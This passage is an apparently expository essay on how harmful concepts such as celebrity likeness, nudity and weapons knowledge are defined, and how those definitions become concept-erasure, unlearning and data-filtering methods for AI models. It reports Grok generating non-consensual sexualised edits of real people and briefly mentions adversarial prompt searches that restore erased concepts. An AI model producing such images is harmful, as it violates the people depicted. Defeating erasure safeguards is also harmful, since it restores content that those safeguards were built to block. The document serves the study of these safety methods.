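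A public life doesn't have that structure. If Sean Connery's estate asked a developer to remove him, the developer could reasonably stop the model from producing his face and voice. Removing the fact that he played James Bond would be less reasonable, because that fact belongs to film history as much as to him. His performances are harder to classify, because every frame of *Dr. No* in which he appears shows both his likeness, which his estate may control, and a character that somebody else owns.

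Facts left in a model can also lead it to reproduce a person's face. If a user asks for "the first actor to play James Bond on film", a model that retains some film history may draw Sean Connery even though the prompt doesn't name him. The estate's request should therefore cover his recognisable face and voice under any description, and specify that his name, his career and the films' plots may stay. The developer would still have to decide what to do when a user asks for Bond in 1962 and the model produces a dark-haired man in a dinner jacket who looks somewhat like Connery.

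## Defining harmful categories such as nudity and dangerous knowledge

Nobody can settle what counts as nudity or dangerous knowledge, because nobody owns these categories, whereas a developer unsure whether a person in a mouse costume counts as Mickey Mouse can ask Disney. Legislatures, courts and companies have written definitions for their own purposes, such as punishing harassment or protecting free speech, and an engineer who borrows one is also adopting a scope chosen for that purpose.

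Most people would not object to a picture of a marble nude, a medical drawing of a naked body, or a photograph of a woman in a swimsuit. They would object to a photograph of a clothed woman that somebody had altered with AI, without asking her, to show her in underwear.

### A statue with the worst score

In *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026) tested a concept-erasure method on nudity and other targets. Because the usual nudity detector raises false alarms, they also had a general-purpose AI model judge the pictures. They told the model that nudity was prohibited, giving "visible genitalia, buttocks, breasts/nipples" as examples, and asked it for a score from 1 (a severe violation) to 5 (no prohibited content).

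In one published example, the original Stable Diffusion drew a statue of a nude woman. The judge gave it a 1, the same score that the instructions assign to graphic violence and child sexual abuse. In another example, the erased model drew a person in a swimsuit, and the judge gave it a 5.

The judge described the statue accurately but gave it the lowest score because its instructions made no exception for art, so the definition is at fault. Under that definition, a model can raise its average score by never drawing classical nudes. Yet another of the paper's tests includes statues among 20 ordinary kinds of object that a model should still draw after a different kind is removed.

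The paper also defines nudity in other ways. To erase it, Lee and colleagues described it with nine terms, including "bare" and "exposed", which also fit trees and brickwork. The terms name male genitals but not female ones. The detector's labels included a man's bare chest and, for all but one set of prompts, bare buttocks. Lee and colleagues consider nudity more abstract than a style or an object because it often depends on a combination of cues, such as posture and how much skin is visible. That may explain why the paper's three definitions cover different things.

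### A list of body parts

The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a federal crime to publish certain sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Such an image must show an identifiable person's uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus or "post-pubescent female nipple", sexual fluids on or from the person's body, or the person engaging in sexually explicit conduct. The Act takes this list from an earlier statute, the U.S. Code's *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images*.

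Two people using this list would agree about most photographs. It doesn't cover the marble nude or the medical drawing, because neither usually shows an identifiable individual. If a medical picture showed a recognisable patient, the Act's exception for reasonable, good-faith disclosure in medical education, diagnosis or treatment could apply. The woman in the swimsuit isn't covered either, because nothing the list names is exposed.

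For the same reason, the Act probably doesn't cover the picture of the woman edited into underwear. That is a serious gap, since it is the only one of the four pictures made to humiliate someone. To be covered, an AI image must also be "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction" to a reasonable person, so an obvious fake can fall outside the Act even if it shows everything on the list.

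Applying the list requires judgment. A transparent bikini is a borderline case for "uncovered". "Sexually explicit conduct" is defined elsewhere in the U.S. Code to include the "lascivious exhibition" of the genitals or pubic area, and lasciviousness has no objective measure. In a 1994 case about images of children, a federal appeals court held that such an exhibition can involve clothed genitals. A prosecutor could therefore argue that the Act covers some underwear pictures, but would have to persuade a court that they were lascivious.

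### What a community will accept

American obscenity law takes the opposite approach and relies on jurors' judgement. Obscenity is sexual material that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect. In *Miller v. California* (1973), a case about mailed brochures for illustrated sex books, the U.S. Supreme Court set out a three-part test. A work is obscene only if it meets all three parts.

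Jurors first ask whether the average person, "applying contemporary community standards", would find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient interest, meaning a shameful or morbid interest in sex. They then ask whether the work shows, in a patently offensive way, sexual conduct that state law has specifically defined. Lastly, they ask whether the work as a whole lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Like the TAKE IT DOWN Act, this test combines a list with an open standard, but here the list is part of the standard rather than the reverse.

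None of the four pictures is obscene under this test. The statue has artistic value, and Burger gave medical books as an example of material with scientific value. The U.S. Supreme Court has also held that nudity alone does not make material obscene. A Georgia jury convicted a cinema manager for showing the film *Carnal Knowledge*, and the state's highest court upheld the conviction by four votes to three, according to MTSU's *Jenkins v. Georgia*, an encyclopedia entry on the case. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction in 1974.

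The picture edited to show the woman in underwear isn't obscene, because it shows no sexual conduct. The jury would not consider what the editing did to her, since the obscenity test concerns how a work affects its audience.

Judges struggled to reach this standard. Justice Potter Stewart wrote in 1964 that he might never succeed in defining hard-core pornography, but that he knew it when he saw it. For years no majority of the Court could agree on a definition. The justices overturned 31 convictions because at least five of them, each applying a personal test, thought the material was protected. Justice Brennan, who had written several earlier definitions, finally concluded that no wording could separate obscenity from protected speech well enough. He complained that nobody could be certain material was obscene until five justices had said so.

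Burger replied that governments could regulate nothing if they needed "god-like precision" to do it, and he accepted that different juries might reach different conclusions about the same material. Such disagreement is tolerable when a jury decides one case after hearing both sides, but conflicting verdicts are no better for training a detector than those in the tattoo case.

Burger also refused to set a single national standard, because people in Maine or Mississippi need not accept what people in Las Vegas tolerate. The Court exempted the question of serious value from local standards in 1987, but the other two parts of the test still vary from place to place. A developer that erases nudity from a model's parameters applies one community's standard everywhere, because the parameters are the same for every user. A filter outside the model could apply different rules in different places.

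### Grok and the bikini edits

The fourth picture became a public controversy in January 2026. For weeks, users of Elon Musk's social network X had been asking Grok, the chatbot of his company xAI, to undress people in photographs they uploaded. Nolan (2026) reports in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* that researchers found Grok was producing thousands of non-consensual sexualised images an hour.

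xAI's rules at the time were poorly suited to these images. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) banned "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner", but a picture of a woman in a bikini isn't obviously pornographic. A more general ban on violating privacy or publicity rights might have covered such a picture, but it didn't mention clothing or editing. A separate rule banned sexualising children.

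The company first limited image generation to paying subscribers, which lawmakers and victims called insulting. The following week it blocked all users from editing pictures of real people into "revealing clothing such as bikinis", Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports. But X blocked newly generated pictures of real people in underwear or similar clothing only in countries where such pictures were illegal, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company finally blocks nude image generation following pressure*. The same picture could therefore be allowed or blocked depending on the user's country and whether the user had started from a photograph.

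Regulators objected mainly to the lack of consent. According to SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026), California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating whether the images broke state law and called the "avalanche" of deepfakes of women and girls shocking. But legislators had often defined the banned content in terms of anatomy. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* notes that California and Virginia had banned deepfakes showing a person's "intimate body parts" or sexual activity in 2019 and 2020. The U.S. Senate has since passed S. 1837, which would amend the section of the U.S. Code that contains the body-part list to let people sue over digital forgeries.

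British law has a longer list in its offence of sharing intimate images, where "exposed" includes breasts, buttocks or genitals that are visible through transparent clothing or covered only by underwear. This definition covers both the transparent bikini and the underwear edit, but lawyers can still argue over whether an ordinary bikini is close enough to underwear.

Musk also distinguished between real and imaginary people. He said Grok could show limited nudity of imaginary adults, similar to what appears in R-rated films, according to The Tatva's *X bans Grok from bikini edits on real people*. That standard is familiar, but it depends on the judgement of the panel that rates the films.

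The company, now called SpaceXSI, wrote a version of these rules into its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026). The policy, in force since August 14, prohibits "undressing or nudifying real persons" or otherwise altering their likeness to show them "in an intimate or sexual context". This wording covers the underwear edit but not the statue, without listing any body part. However, "intimate" is vague. A picture of a real politician in swimming trunks might count as intimate in a bedroom but not at a crowded beach.

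The table compares the four pictures under each definition. The judge's answers for the medical drawing and the underwear edit are inferred from its instructions.

| Picture | Judge used by Lee and colleagues | TAKE IT DOWN Act | *Miller* test | SpaceXSI policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marble nude | Severe violation | Not covered | Not obscene | Allowed |
| Medical drawing | Probably a violation | Not covered | Not obscene | Allowed |
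| Woman in a swimsuit | No violation | Not covered | Not obscene | Allowed |
| Clothed woman edited into underwear | Depends on how much skin shows | Probably not covered | Not obscene | Prohibited |

Only the company policy matches the common view of all four pictures. The AI judge comes closest to the opposite view, because it condemns the statue and might well approve the edited photograph. But even a well-drawn rule has to be enforced. Months after the January changes, reporters still found sexualised deepfakes of famous women on Grok's website, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. The company removed them only after the reporters asked about them.

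### Why a filter cannot see consent

Suppose an actress poses in underwear for an advertisement. Someone else then makes an AI picture of her in the same underwear and pose, and the two files are identical. She agreed only to the advertisement. A program that receives only the picture must give both files the same answer, so it will be wrong about one of them however well its developers train it.

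Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests to show a photographed person in swimwear. In 300 of them (an invented figure), users want to see themselves in a swimsuit, and in the other 700 the person in the photograph doesn't know about the request. If the pictures look alike, the filter can refuse everything and wrongly block 300 requests, or allow everything and wrong 700 people. Refusing a random half would produce about 500 errors. No filter that works from the pictures alone can average fewer than 300 errors, even with a better detector of skin or swimsuits.

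Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, consent must be affirmative, conscious and voluntary, and free from force, fraud, misrepresentation or coercion. It also applies only to a particular use, so someone who agrees to the making of a picture, or sends it to a partner, has not agreed to its publication. The same file can therefore be legal to keep on a phone and illegal to publish on a website. To convict someone over an AI image of an adult, a prosecutor must also prove other facts that the image doesn't show: that the person depicted had not voluntarily exposed its contents in a public or commercial setting, that the image is not a matter of public concern, and that its publication caused harm or was meant to.

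Congress dealt with this by letting the person depicted report the image. Someone who finds an intimate image of themselves on a platform that hosts users' posts can send a signed request, briefly stating their good-faith belief that it is not consensual. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. It isn't liable for a good-faith removal even if the image later proves lawful. The procedure will therefore remove some images that it shouldn't, but it relies on the only person who reliably knows whether they consented.

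An image generator has to allow or refuse a request before the picture exists, so it can't rely on complaints. SpaceXSI therefore bans edits that undress people, which its system can detect, instead of non-consensual pictures. If a user uploads a photograph of a clothed woman and the model returns her in underwear, a system that compares the two pictures can tell that the model undressed her. A ban on such edits is therefore far easier to automate than a ban on non-consensual pictures. Read literally, it also refuses the 300 people who wanted to try on a swimsuit, and it can't distinguish a photograph of a real woman from a realistic picture of an invented one.

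xAI uses a different definition once a picture exists. Its *Reporting non-consensual intimate content* invites complaints about images that show identifiable people in intimate or sexually explicit settings "without their consent". It is probably sensible to have the generator follow a rule about visible content and leave consent, which is what actually matters, to the people who handle complaints.

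### Multiple-choice questions about weapons

Whether a text is dangerous also depends on the reader's purpose and what the reader already knows, neither of which the text shows. The same paragraph on how a virus spreads may help a nurse, a vaccine researcher or somebody planning an attack. Dangerous knowledge is also harder to list than nudity, because the list itself might help an attacker.

A developer can delete a scientific paper on designing new viruses from the data before training. But knowledge of how to make a toxic molecule is a pattern, like an artist's style, rather than a file. Bogen and colleagues see no obvious way to turn a request to remove such knowledge into a task for an algorithm.

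In 2024 Nathaniel Li, Alexander Pan and colleagues published the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that gave researchers a concrete stand-in for dangerous knowledge. It has 1,273 questions on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on computer security. Publishing questions about how to build weapons would itself be hazardous, so the team screened out sensitive material and asked about closely related knowledge. They reasoned that a model without the related knowledge would probably lack the dangerous knowledge too.

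Because the benchmark was public and gave a single score, researchers soon adopted it as a standard test of whether a model had "unlearned" hazardous knowledge. In practice, "hazardous" came to mean "useful for answering these questions". Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%, and unlearning counts as successful if the model's score falls close to that.

Li and colleagues also introduced an unlearning method that pushes a model's internal representations of hazardous text in a random direction. In the language model Zephyr, the method cut the score on the biology questions from about 64% to 31%, while the score on a broad test of academic subjects fell only from about 58% to 57%. Within that broad test, however, the model became much worse at introductory virology and computer security, which are undergraduate subjects that nobody had asked to remove. Lee and colleagues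 later adapted the method for images.

That damage is hard to avoid because ordinary and hazardous biology share most of their facts, such as how cells work, how infections spread and how immune systems respond. A fact can be harmless alone and contribute to harm only in combination with others, so a filter that checks one passage at a time will let through ten harmless textbook passages that together supply something dangerous.

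The multiple-choice format also makes WMDP scores harder to interpret. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues found in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that models could get about a third of the biology questions right from the answer options alone. A score above the 25% expected from guessing is therefore weak evidence of hazardous knowledge. A low score doesn't prove safety either, since WMDP deliberately excludes the most dangerous material. The benchmark is meant only as a proxy, and it gives reasonable evidence that a model has lost some of the background knowledge an attacker would need.

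### Filtering the training data

Some developers now try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. When OpenAI released its gpt-oss models for public download in August 2025, it said it had filtered the training data for harmful content, especially hazardous biological knowledge. It reused an earlier model's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material. These categories only name subjects, so someone still had to decide which documents about nuclear physics, for example, were harmful.

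Anthropic described an experiment on the same four subjects that month. Its researchers used a classifier to score documents for harmful information, removed those with high scores and trained models on the rest. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filtering had a modest effect, removing a third of the model's advantage over guessing (2.9 of 8.7 percentage points). It caused no significant loss on ordinary tasks.

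O'Brien, Casper and colleagues got a larger effect with a narrower target. They filtered for a stand-in, which they call "biothreat proxy knowledge". A program first searched each document for terms on a blocklist. If a document contained at least two of them, a trained classifier decided whether to remove it. The blocklist is a precise rule that a computer can check quickly, and the classifier adds some of the judgement that a list lacks.

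The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the filtered data. The models scored near chance on the biology questions and showed no measurable loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted relearning the material when trained on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text on biological threats, which is much better than most unlearning methods achieve on a finished model. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt or a search tool retrieved it.

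Filtering hazardous documents out of training data can also remove harmless material on the same subject, as well as harming unrelated abilities. Suppose, with invented figures, that a collection has 100 million documents, of which 2 million are about biology and 10,000 are hazardous. A filter that catches 95% of the hazardous documents and wrongly removes 1% of the others leaves 500 hazardous documents in the data and deletes about a million harmless ones. Nobody would notice those deletions if they were spread evenly, but a filter for hazardous biology will make most of its mistakes on other biology. If all of them fall there, the collection loses about half its biology documents, and the developer can still truthfully report an error rate of 1%.

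### Choosing between lists and standards

A list is predictable, and a program can apply it at scale without legal judgment, but it fails on cases its writers didn't foresee. Laws that referred to uncovered body parts didn't cover images edited to show people in bikinis, and instructions that mentioned breasts and buttocks led to a statue being classified as prohibited. A blocklist of biological terms will flag a history of epidemics and miss a dangerous passage that uses unusual vocabulary.

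An open standard can fit the harm much better. For example, one standard in Anthropic's 2025 safety policy was whether a model could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use weapons of mass destruction. That is close to what people worry about, and experts can spend several weeks debating whether one model meets it. They can't do that for every document in a training set, so someone has to translate the standard into terms and labelled examples, and the filter applies those instead of the standard itself.

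For sexual images, each of the two approaches can make up for the other's gaps. A developer can block edits that undress a real person, allow statues and medical drawings, and have people decide the remaining complaints. A woman whose photo was edited to show her in underwear may find the picture and report it, and the developer can then see where its rule failed. Dangerous knowledge rarely leads to such complaints, because the person who obtained it has no reason to report it and any victims are unlikely to know that a model was involved. The developer therefore has far fewer chances to discover that it drew the boundary in the wrong place.

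## Turning a definition into an instruction for the model

Concept erasure means altering a trained image generator, or steering it as it runs, so that it stops producing a target concept. Even if Disney wrote a definition of Mickey Mouse that every judge accepted, an engineer would still have to translate it into an erasure algorithm's inputs, such as a word, a set of pictures or a list of things to leave alone. Any part of the definition that these inputs don't express has no effect on the model.

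### The erasure objective

Many erasure methods work by substitution. When a user asks for a Van Gogh painting, the altered model should do what the original model would have done if asked for a painting. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SELECT*, give a general formula for these methods. In slightly simplified notation, the algorithm looks for the change Δ that makes this total as small as possible:

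D( f(W+Δ, t), f(W, a) ) + λ × D( f(W+Δ, R), f(W, R) )

W stands for the model's original parameters and Δ for the changes to them. The target is t ("Van Gogh painting"), the anchor is a ("painting"), and R is the retain set, the concepts the model must keep. f(W, a) is the original model's behaviour when a user asks for the anchor, and f(W+Δ, t) is the altered model's behaviour when a user asks for the target. D measures how much two behaviours differ.

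The left-hand part is therefore small when the altered model responds to "Van Gogh painting" as the original responded to "painting". The right-hand part is a penalty that grows as the altered model's drawings of the retained concepts move further from the original's, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drastic edit scores 0.1 on the left-hand part but 0.5 on the penalty, because it also spoils Gauguin, while a gentler edit scores 0.3 and 0.1. With λ at 0.2, the totals are 0.20 for the drastic edit and 0.32 for the gentler one, so the algorithm selects the drastic edit. Raising λ to 1 changes the totals to 0.6 and 0.4, so the algorithm selects the gentler edit instead.

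A person's judgement enters the formula in three places. People choose the words or pictures that stand for the target, the anchor that determines what users get instead, and the retain set R, which contains the only concepts the penalty protects. In principle R is everything else the model can draw, but when Zhang and colleagues erased objects, they gave the algorithm about five concepts to protect for each target. If any of these three choices is poor, an algorithm that works perfectly can still produce the wrong model.

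### Erasing "cat"

Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) built EraseBench, presented in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, to test how erasing one concept affects related concepts. It covers more than 100 concepts, including animals, artists and household objects. For each animal they wanted to erase, they listed other names for it, which should disappear too, and similar animals, which should stay. They generated at least 100 pictures per concept and used CLIP to judge whether each picture showed what its prompt described.

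ESD, one of the methods tested, needs little more than the word "cat" as its instruction. Stable Diffusion starts from random noise. At each step, it predicts which part of the picture is noise and removes some of it. ESD compares the prediction for "cat" with the prediction for an empty prompt, then trains the model so that "cat" has the opposite effect. If the model predicts 0.2 at some point in the picture without a prompt and 0.5 with "cat", the word adds 0.3. At a strength of 1, ESD trains the model to predict 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 for "cat".

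The table shows how often CLIP recognised the requested animal or object before and after erasure. It also includes two other methods, UCE and Receler, for comparison. UCE uses a formula to rewrite the layers through which a prompt influences the picture. Receler adds small new layers and trains them against prompts designed to defeat the erasure.

| Prompt | Intended result | Before | ESD | UCE | Receler |
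|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Disappear | 100% | 14% | 47% | 5% |
| Kitten | Disappear | 100% | 29% | 73% | 2% |
| British Shorthair | Disappear | 90% | 47% | 64% | 14% |
| Lynx | Stay | 94% | 75% | 69% | 12% |
| Tiger | Stay | 100% | 94% | 90% | 27% |
| Panther | Stay | 84% | 42% | 68% | 15% |
| House | Stay | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

ESD removed most pictures of "cat" but only about half of the British Shorthairs, which are cats. It also removed about half of the panthers, which should have stayed, so the same one-word instruction was both too narrow and too broad. Adjusting the strength of the edit alone wouldn't fix this, since a stronger edit would probably remove more panthers along with the remaining British Shorthairs. Receler, the most thorough method in the table, also removed most of the tigers and lynxes. UCE kept more of the panthers but left nearly half of the cats.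 ESD made both errors on average across ten animals, cutting recognition of the target from 87% to 25%, of its other names from 90% to 51%, and of similar animals from 85% to 66%.

All three methods left houses alone, so an engineer who checked only unrelated objects would have found no damage.

A language model helped to write the list that determines which of these results count as errors. Amara and colleagues asked it for paraphrases of each concept and for similar concepts, and people then checked that image generators could draw them. Lynxes, tigers and panthers all belong to the cat family. If the requester had meant the whole family, ESD's loss of panthers would be a partial success, and its 94% figure for tigers would be its worst failure.

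Amara and colleagues tried to fix the distortions by adding animals similar to cats, such as the panther, to the retain set one by one. In their published examples, pictures of those animals improved, although not to their original quality, but cats gradually reappeared. Adding a house, an elephant and a boat instead didn't prevent the distortions. The model presumably draws cats and panthers with many of the same parameters, so a penalty that protects panthers also preserves some of its ability to draw cats.

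### What to draw instead

The requester usually cares only that the target disappears, but the choice of anchor affects both how strongly the target is suppressed and how much neighbouring concepts are damaged. Zhang and colleagues erased ten targets with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the anchor. Anchors that nearly repeated the target, such as "kitten" for "cat", hardly suppressed it. Distant anchors, such as "chair" or "airplane", suppressed it six times as strongly but did more than three times as much damage to neighbouring concepts. Siblings, the paper's term for concepts in the same category that can't also be the target, such as "wolf" or "rabbit", achieved about 60% of the distant anchors' suppression with half the damage.

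This fits Tok's experiment on faces, in which the nearest look-alike was a poor anchor. Even Tok's best anchors were other human faces, so they were siblings too.

SELECT chooses siblings automatically. A language model proposes candidates, and a program discards those that share too many associations with the target, because words such as "wound" and "stain" in a prompt can bring "blood" back after it has been replaced. The program then ranks the remaining candidates by how natural a prompt sounds after the swap. The best one becomes the anchor, and the next few become the retain set. Zhang and colleagues tested this on nine animals, objects and characters, using an existing erasure algorithm, SPEED. CLIP still recognised the target in 0.5% of pictures, compared with 35.6% when the anchor was always a general word such as "ground". It recognised neighbouring concepts around 92% of the time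 in both cases.

This large gain comes entirely from a better instruction. But the anchor that works best technically can be a poor choice for other reasons. SELECT replaced "Spider-Man" with "Batman", so a developer who used it to satisfy Spider-Man's owner would be giving users who asked for Spider-Man a character that belongs to DC Comics. Mickey Mouse's siblings in the ten-target test were Donald Duck, Goofy, Pluto, Bugs Bunny, SpongeBob SquarePants and Hello Kitty, which all have owners too. An artist's siblings are other artistic styles, and redirecting requests for Hollie Mengert's style to another living illustrator would give that illustrator a reason to complain.

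For nudity, Zhang and colleagues used "a gardener in overalls and long sleeves" and "a gardener planting flowers in a public park" as anchors. With SPEED, a nudity detector found 15 exposed body parts across a standard set of prompts, compared with 75 when the anchor was "a person wearing clothes" and 647 before any erasure. The long sleeves may have lowered the count, because the detector also counts exposed armpits. The gardener anchors also changed the images for ordinary prompts more than the plainer anchor did. A user who asked for a classical nude would get someone in overalls, which may be acceptable in a children's app but not at an art school.

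### Names, phrases, pictures and graphs

The simplest way to specify a target is to name it, but a name covers little beyond the prompts that contain it. *Erasing with Precision* (Fuchi and Takagi, 2025) gives the example of using a method called SPM to erase "Van Gogh style" from Stable Diffusion. The model still produces swirls in his style when given the prompt "A painting of starry night", which doesn't mention him.

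Using many phrases should close some of these gaps. *Beyond Text Prompts* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called TICoE, which first asks a language model to expand a word such as "church" into phrases like "gothic church", "ancient stone church" and "church tower". The generator turns each phrase into a list of numbers, and TICoE trains on random weighted averages of those lists. If two phrases had the lists (0.2, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.4), an equal mixture would be (0.4, 0.6). Because the weights are never negative and add up to one, every mixture lies between the original lists. The target is therefore a region instead of a point, much as *PIU* blends photographs of one person to cover the faces in between.

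The region still covers only what the listed phrases cover. Someone also has to decide whether to include "church tower". Including it would put a town hall with a similar tower at some risk.

Reference pictures can show a model what a written definition leaves out, but they also show things that nobody meant to include. Co-Erasing, an earlier method that combines words with reference pictures, erased guns better than the methods that use only words, but it also made the model worse at drawing other objects. In Li and colleagues' test, the share of camera prompts that produced a recognisable camera fell from 92.5% to 39.7%, and the rates for phones and umbrellas fell to about 55%. The pictures presumably taught the model to avoid small dark objects that people hold, as well as guns. A copyright owner who defines Yoda with a folder of film stills runs the same risk, since the stills also contain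 robes, swamps and other actors.

TICoE also uses pictures, but examines each at several scales to separate the object from its surroundings. After it erased "gun", the score for cameras was still 92.1%. An attack that searches for prompts to bring guns back succeeded 2% of the time, compared with 10% for Co-Erasing and 20% for ESD. TICoE seems to improve both removal of the target and preservation of other concepts, though on only a few targets that its developers chose. The reference pictures come from an unaltered copy of Stable Diffusion prompted with "a photo of" the target, so the model's own depictions of a gun, rather than an independent definition, determine what the algorithm removes.

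*GrOCE* (Han, Ge and colleagues, 2025) specifies the target as part of a graph, a network of words linked by similar meaning. The program starts at the target word, follows links for at most two steps, and scores the words it reaches by how strongly they connect to the target. The eight highest-scoring words form the target's cluster. The program then deletes the words most closely tied to that cluster from a user's prompt and passes the rest to the model. Without the clustering step, deleting "Snoopy" ruined pictures of other things.

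With that step, other characters came out exactly as before, which no other method in the comparison achieved. This is because GrOCE never changes the model's parameters, so a prompt that contains none of the words it deletes reaches the same model unchanged. GrOCE works like a carefully designed word filter, and the model can still draw Snoopy if a user finds a description that the graph doesn't connect with him.

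The graph also needs limits, and Han and colleagues set them by hand at eight words for the cluster and two steps for the path. Different settings would define a different target. In their illustration for "bear", the cluster includes "grizzly" and "panda". EraseBench lists the grizzly as another name for the bear, but the panda as a similar animal that the model must still be able to generate. If GrOCE worked exactly as its illustration suggests, it would also remove pandas, which EraseBench would count as damage.

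### Protecting the neighbours

Fine-grained categories are a harder test because neighbouring concepts are more alike. In *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026) erased individual types of flower and breeds of dog while trying to keep the others.

The method finds the target concept's neighbours by searching Wikipedia article titles for similar terms. It drops abstract terms and those with few page views, then ranks the rest by visual similarity. Next, it weakens the directions in the model's internal values that represent the target, and restores some of what the target shares with its neighbours. Finally, it looks for parts of the image being generated where the target is still active and sets the model's internal values there to zero.

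The results were better than those of most earlier methods, but erasure was sometimes incomplete and also damaged related concepts. After Shi and colleagues erased the camellia, 12% of requests for one still produced it, and the model drew other flowers correctly 84% of the time. An earlier method that also edits only part of the picture left 92% of the camellias. RECE removed every camellia but kept only 70% of the other flowers. For the bluetick, a hunting dog, the neighbour-aware method removed the target completely and kept 76% of the other breeds. These figures count the original model's accuracy as 100%, so erasing one breed made about a quarter of the requests for other breeds fail.

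Choosing neighbours by page views is sensible for dogs but doubtful for protecting artists. If a developer erased a famous painter, the method would protect other painters with popular Wikipedia articles. The model might lose just as much of its ability to imitate a little-known painter with a similar style, but that painter would never appear on the list of neighbours to protect. SELECT has a related problem when there are many targets. When Zhang and colleagues erased 100 celebrities together, a celebrity's siblings were sometimes also due to be erased, so the team used one fixed list of people to protect instead.

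### Are proper nouns easier to erase?

Fuchi and Takagi compared eleven erasure methods on 18 targets and found that some targets were much easier to erase than others. When a prompt named the target directly, such as "Pikachu", a method scored zero if the target was still visible. Otherwise, its score rose towards 1 the more closely a description of the new picture matched a description of the old one. For characters and logos, every method averaged at least 0.94, and the results for celebrities were almost identical. Averages for ordinary objects ranged from 0.49 to 0.96, because many methods did badly on some or all of "cat", "dog" and "frog". ESD's average of 0.49, about half its score for celebrities, is what it would get if it failed completely on those three animals and succeeded on the other three objects.

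Proper nouns seem easier to erase than common nouns. One likely reason is that captions usually call Pikachu by his name, while people who post a picture of a cat may write "kitten" or "tabby", or not name the animal at all. Changing how the model responds to "Pikachu" therefore covers most of the ways a user would ask for him.

The grammar probably matters less than how varied the concept is, though. The three easy objects in the study were the tench (a freshwater fish), the gas pump and the golf ball. All are common nouns, but each looks much the same in every picture. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with "ground" as the anchor, CLIP still recognised 92% of cats and 75% of dogs after erasure, but only 8% of corgis. Spider-Man (19%) was harder to erase than "pig" or "banana" (2% or less).

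Erasing an artist's name can do little to remove the artist's style. Every method scored above 0.92 when the prompt asked for the style directly, but when the prompt only described the style, the best average was 0.58 and most were below 0.35. The methods handled descriptions of characters and celebrities better, though some still produced Donald Trump from certain descriptions. A name is a convenient instruction, but it can make the target look more precisely specified than it is.

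This favours characters and famous people over categories such as nudity or weapons. A studio can give the algorithm a usable list of names, while someone who wants nudity removed has to start with a broad word, many synonyms and pictures with little in common. The advantage also depends on fame. The eighth grader in Senator Coons's example has a name, but the model probably never learned to connect it with her face. Erasing her name won't stop a classmate from uploading a photograph of her to make a fake picture.

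### Facts that belong to both sets

Language models have the same difficulty, because the target text and similar texts can contain the same facts. For example, a news agency may want its report of an earthquake removed from a model, even though an encyclopedia gives the same magnitude and date in other words.

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) built a test called DUSK around this problem. They invented 120 professors and wrote five documents about them, each in a different style, such as an interview or a list. Sixty professors appear in all five documents. The other 60 are divided equally, so each document has 12 who appear nowhere else. The model learns all five documents, and the engineer then has to make it forget one.

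That document describes 72 professors, but the model should forget the facts about only 12 of them. It should keep the facts about the other 60 because four other documents support them. It should also forget the document's exact wording, even where it keeps the facts. This is close to the copyright rule that an author can own a description but not the facts in it, and DUSK is unusual in turning that rule into something a program can check.

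Jeung and colleagues tested nine unlearning methods. Most could remove a document's wording, but they often failed to remove the facts found only in that document without also damaging the facts it shares with other documents. If an engineer gives such a method the whole document as its forget set, nothing in the instruction distinguishes the 60 shared professors from the other 12, so the retain set has to supply that information.

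Every professor in DUSK is invented, so the researchers know where each fact appears. A developer with billions of real documents doesn't know which facts in a news report also appear elsewhere. *SUITE*, another work on unlearning in language models, points out that the forget set is finite, but nobody can list everything a model should retain. Adding examples to the retain set helps only if they include the facts that the edit would damage, and the developer may not find out which facts those are until the model has lost them.

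### A proof that depends on the labels

Some methods come with a mathematical guarantee. One of the clearest examples is LEACE, which Nora Belrose and colleagues published in 2023. It works on the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent its inputs. Someone labels each input 1 if it shows the concept and 0 if it doesn't. LEACE then changes the lists so that no linear classifier can recover the label from them.

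A linear classifier multiplies each number in a list by a weight, adds up the results and answers "yes" if the total is high enough. Belrose and colleagues proved that such a classifier gains nothing from the lists exactly when

average list for inputs labelled 1 = average list for inputs labelled 0

"Gains nothing" means that, under any of the usual (convex) measures of error, a linear classifier does no better than one that gives every input the same answer. LEACE makes the smallest linear change to the lists that sets the two averages equal. The guarantee is exact for the data and labels LEACE is given, but it doesn't cover classifiers with curved boundaries or the many non-linear steps inside an image generator.

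Suppose a model represents cartoon mice with two numbers. The first is 1 for round ears and −1 for pointed ears, and the second is 1 for gloves and −1 for bare hands. There are four pictures:

| Picture | Ears, gloves | After erasing "round ears" | After erasing "round ears and gloves" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round ears, gloves | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Round ears, bare hands | (1, −1) | (0, −1) | (1, −1) |
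| Pointed ears, gloves | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Pointed ears, bare hands | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) | (0, 0) |

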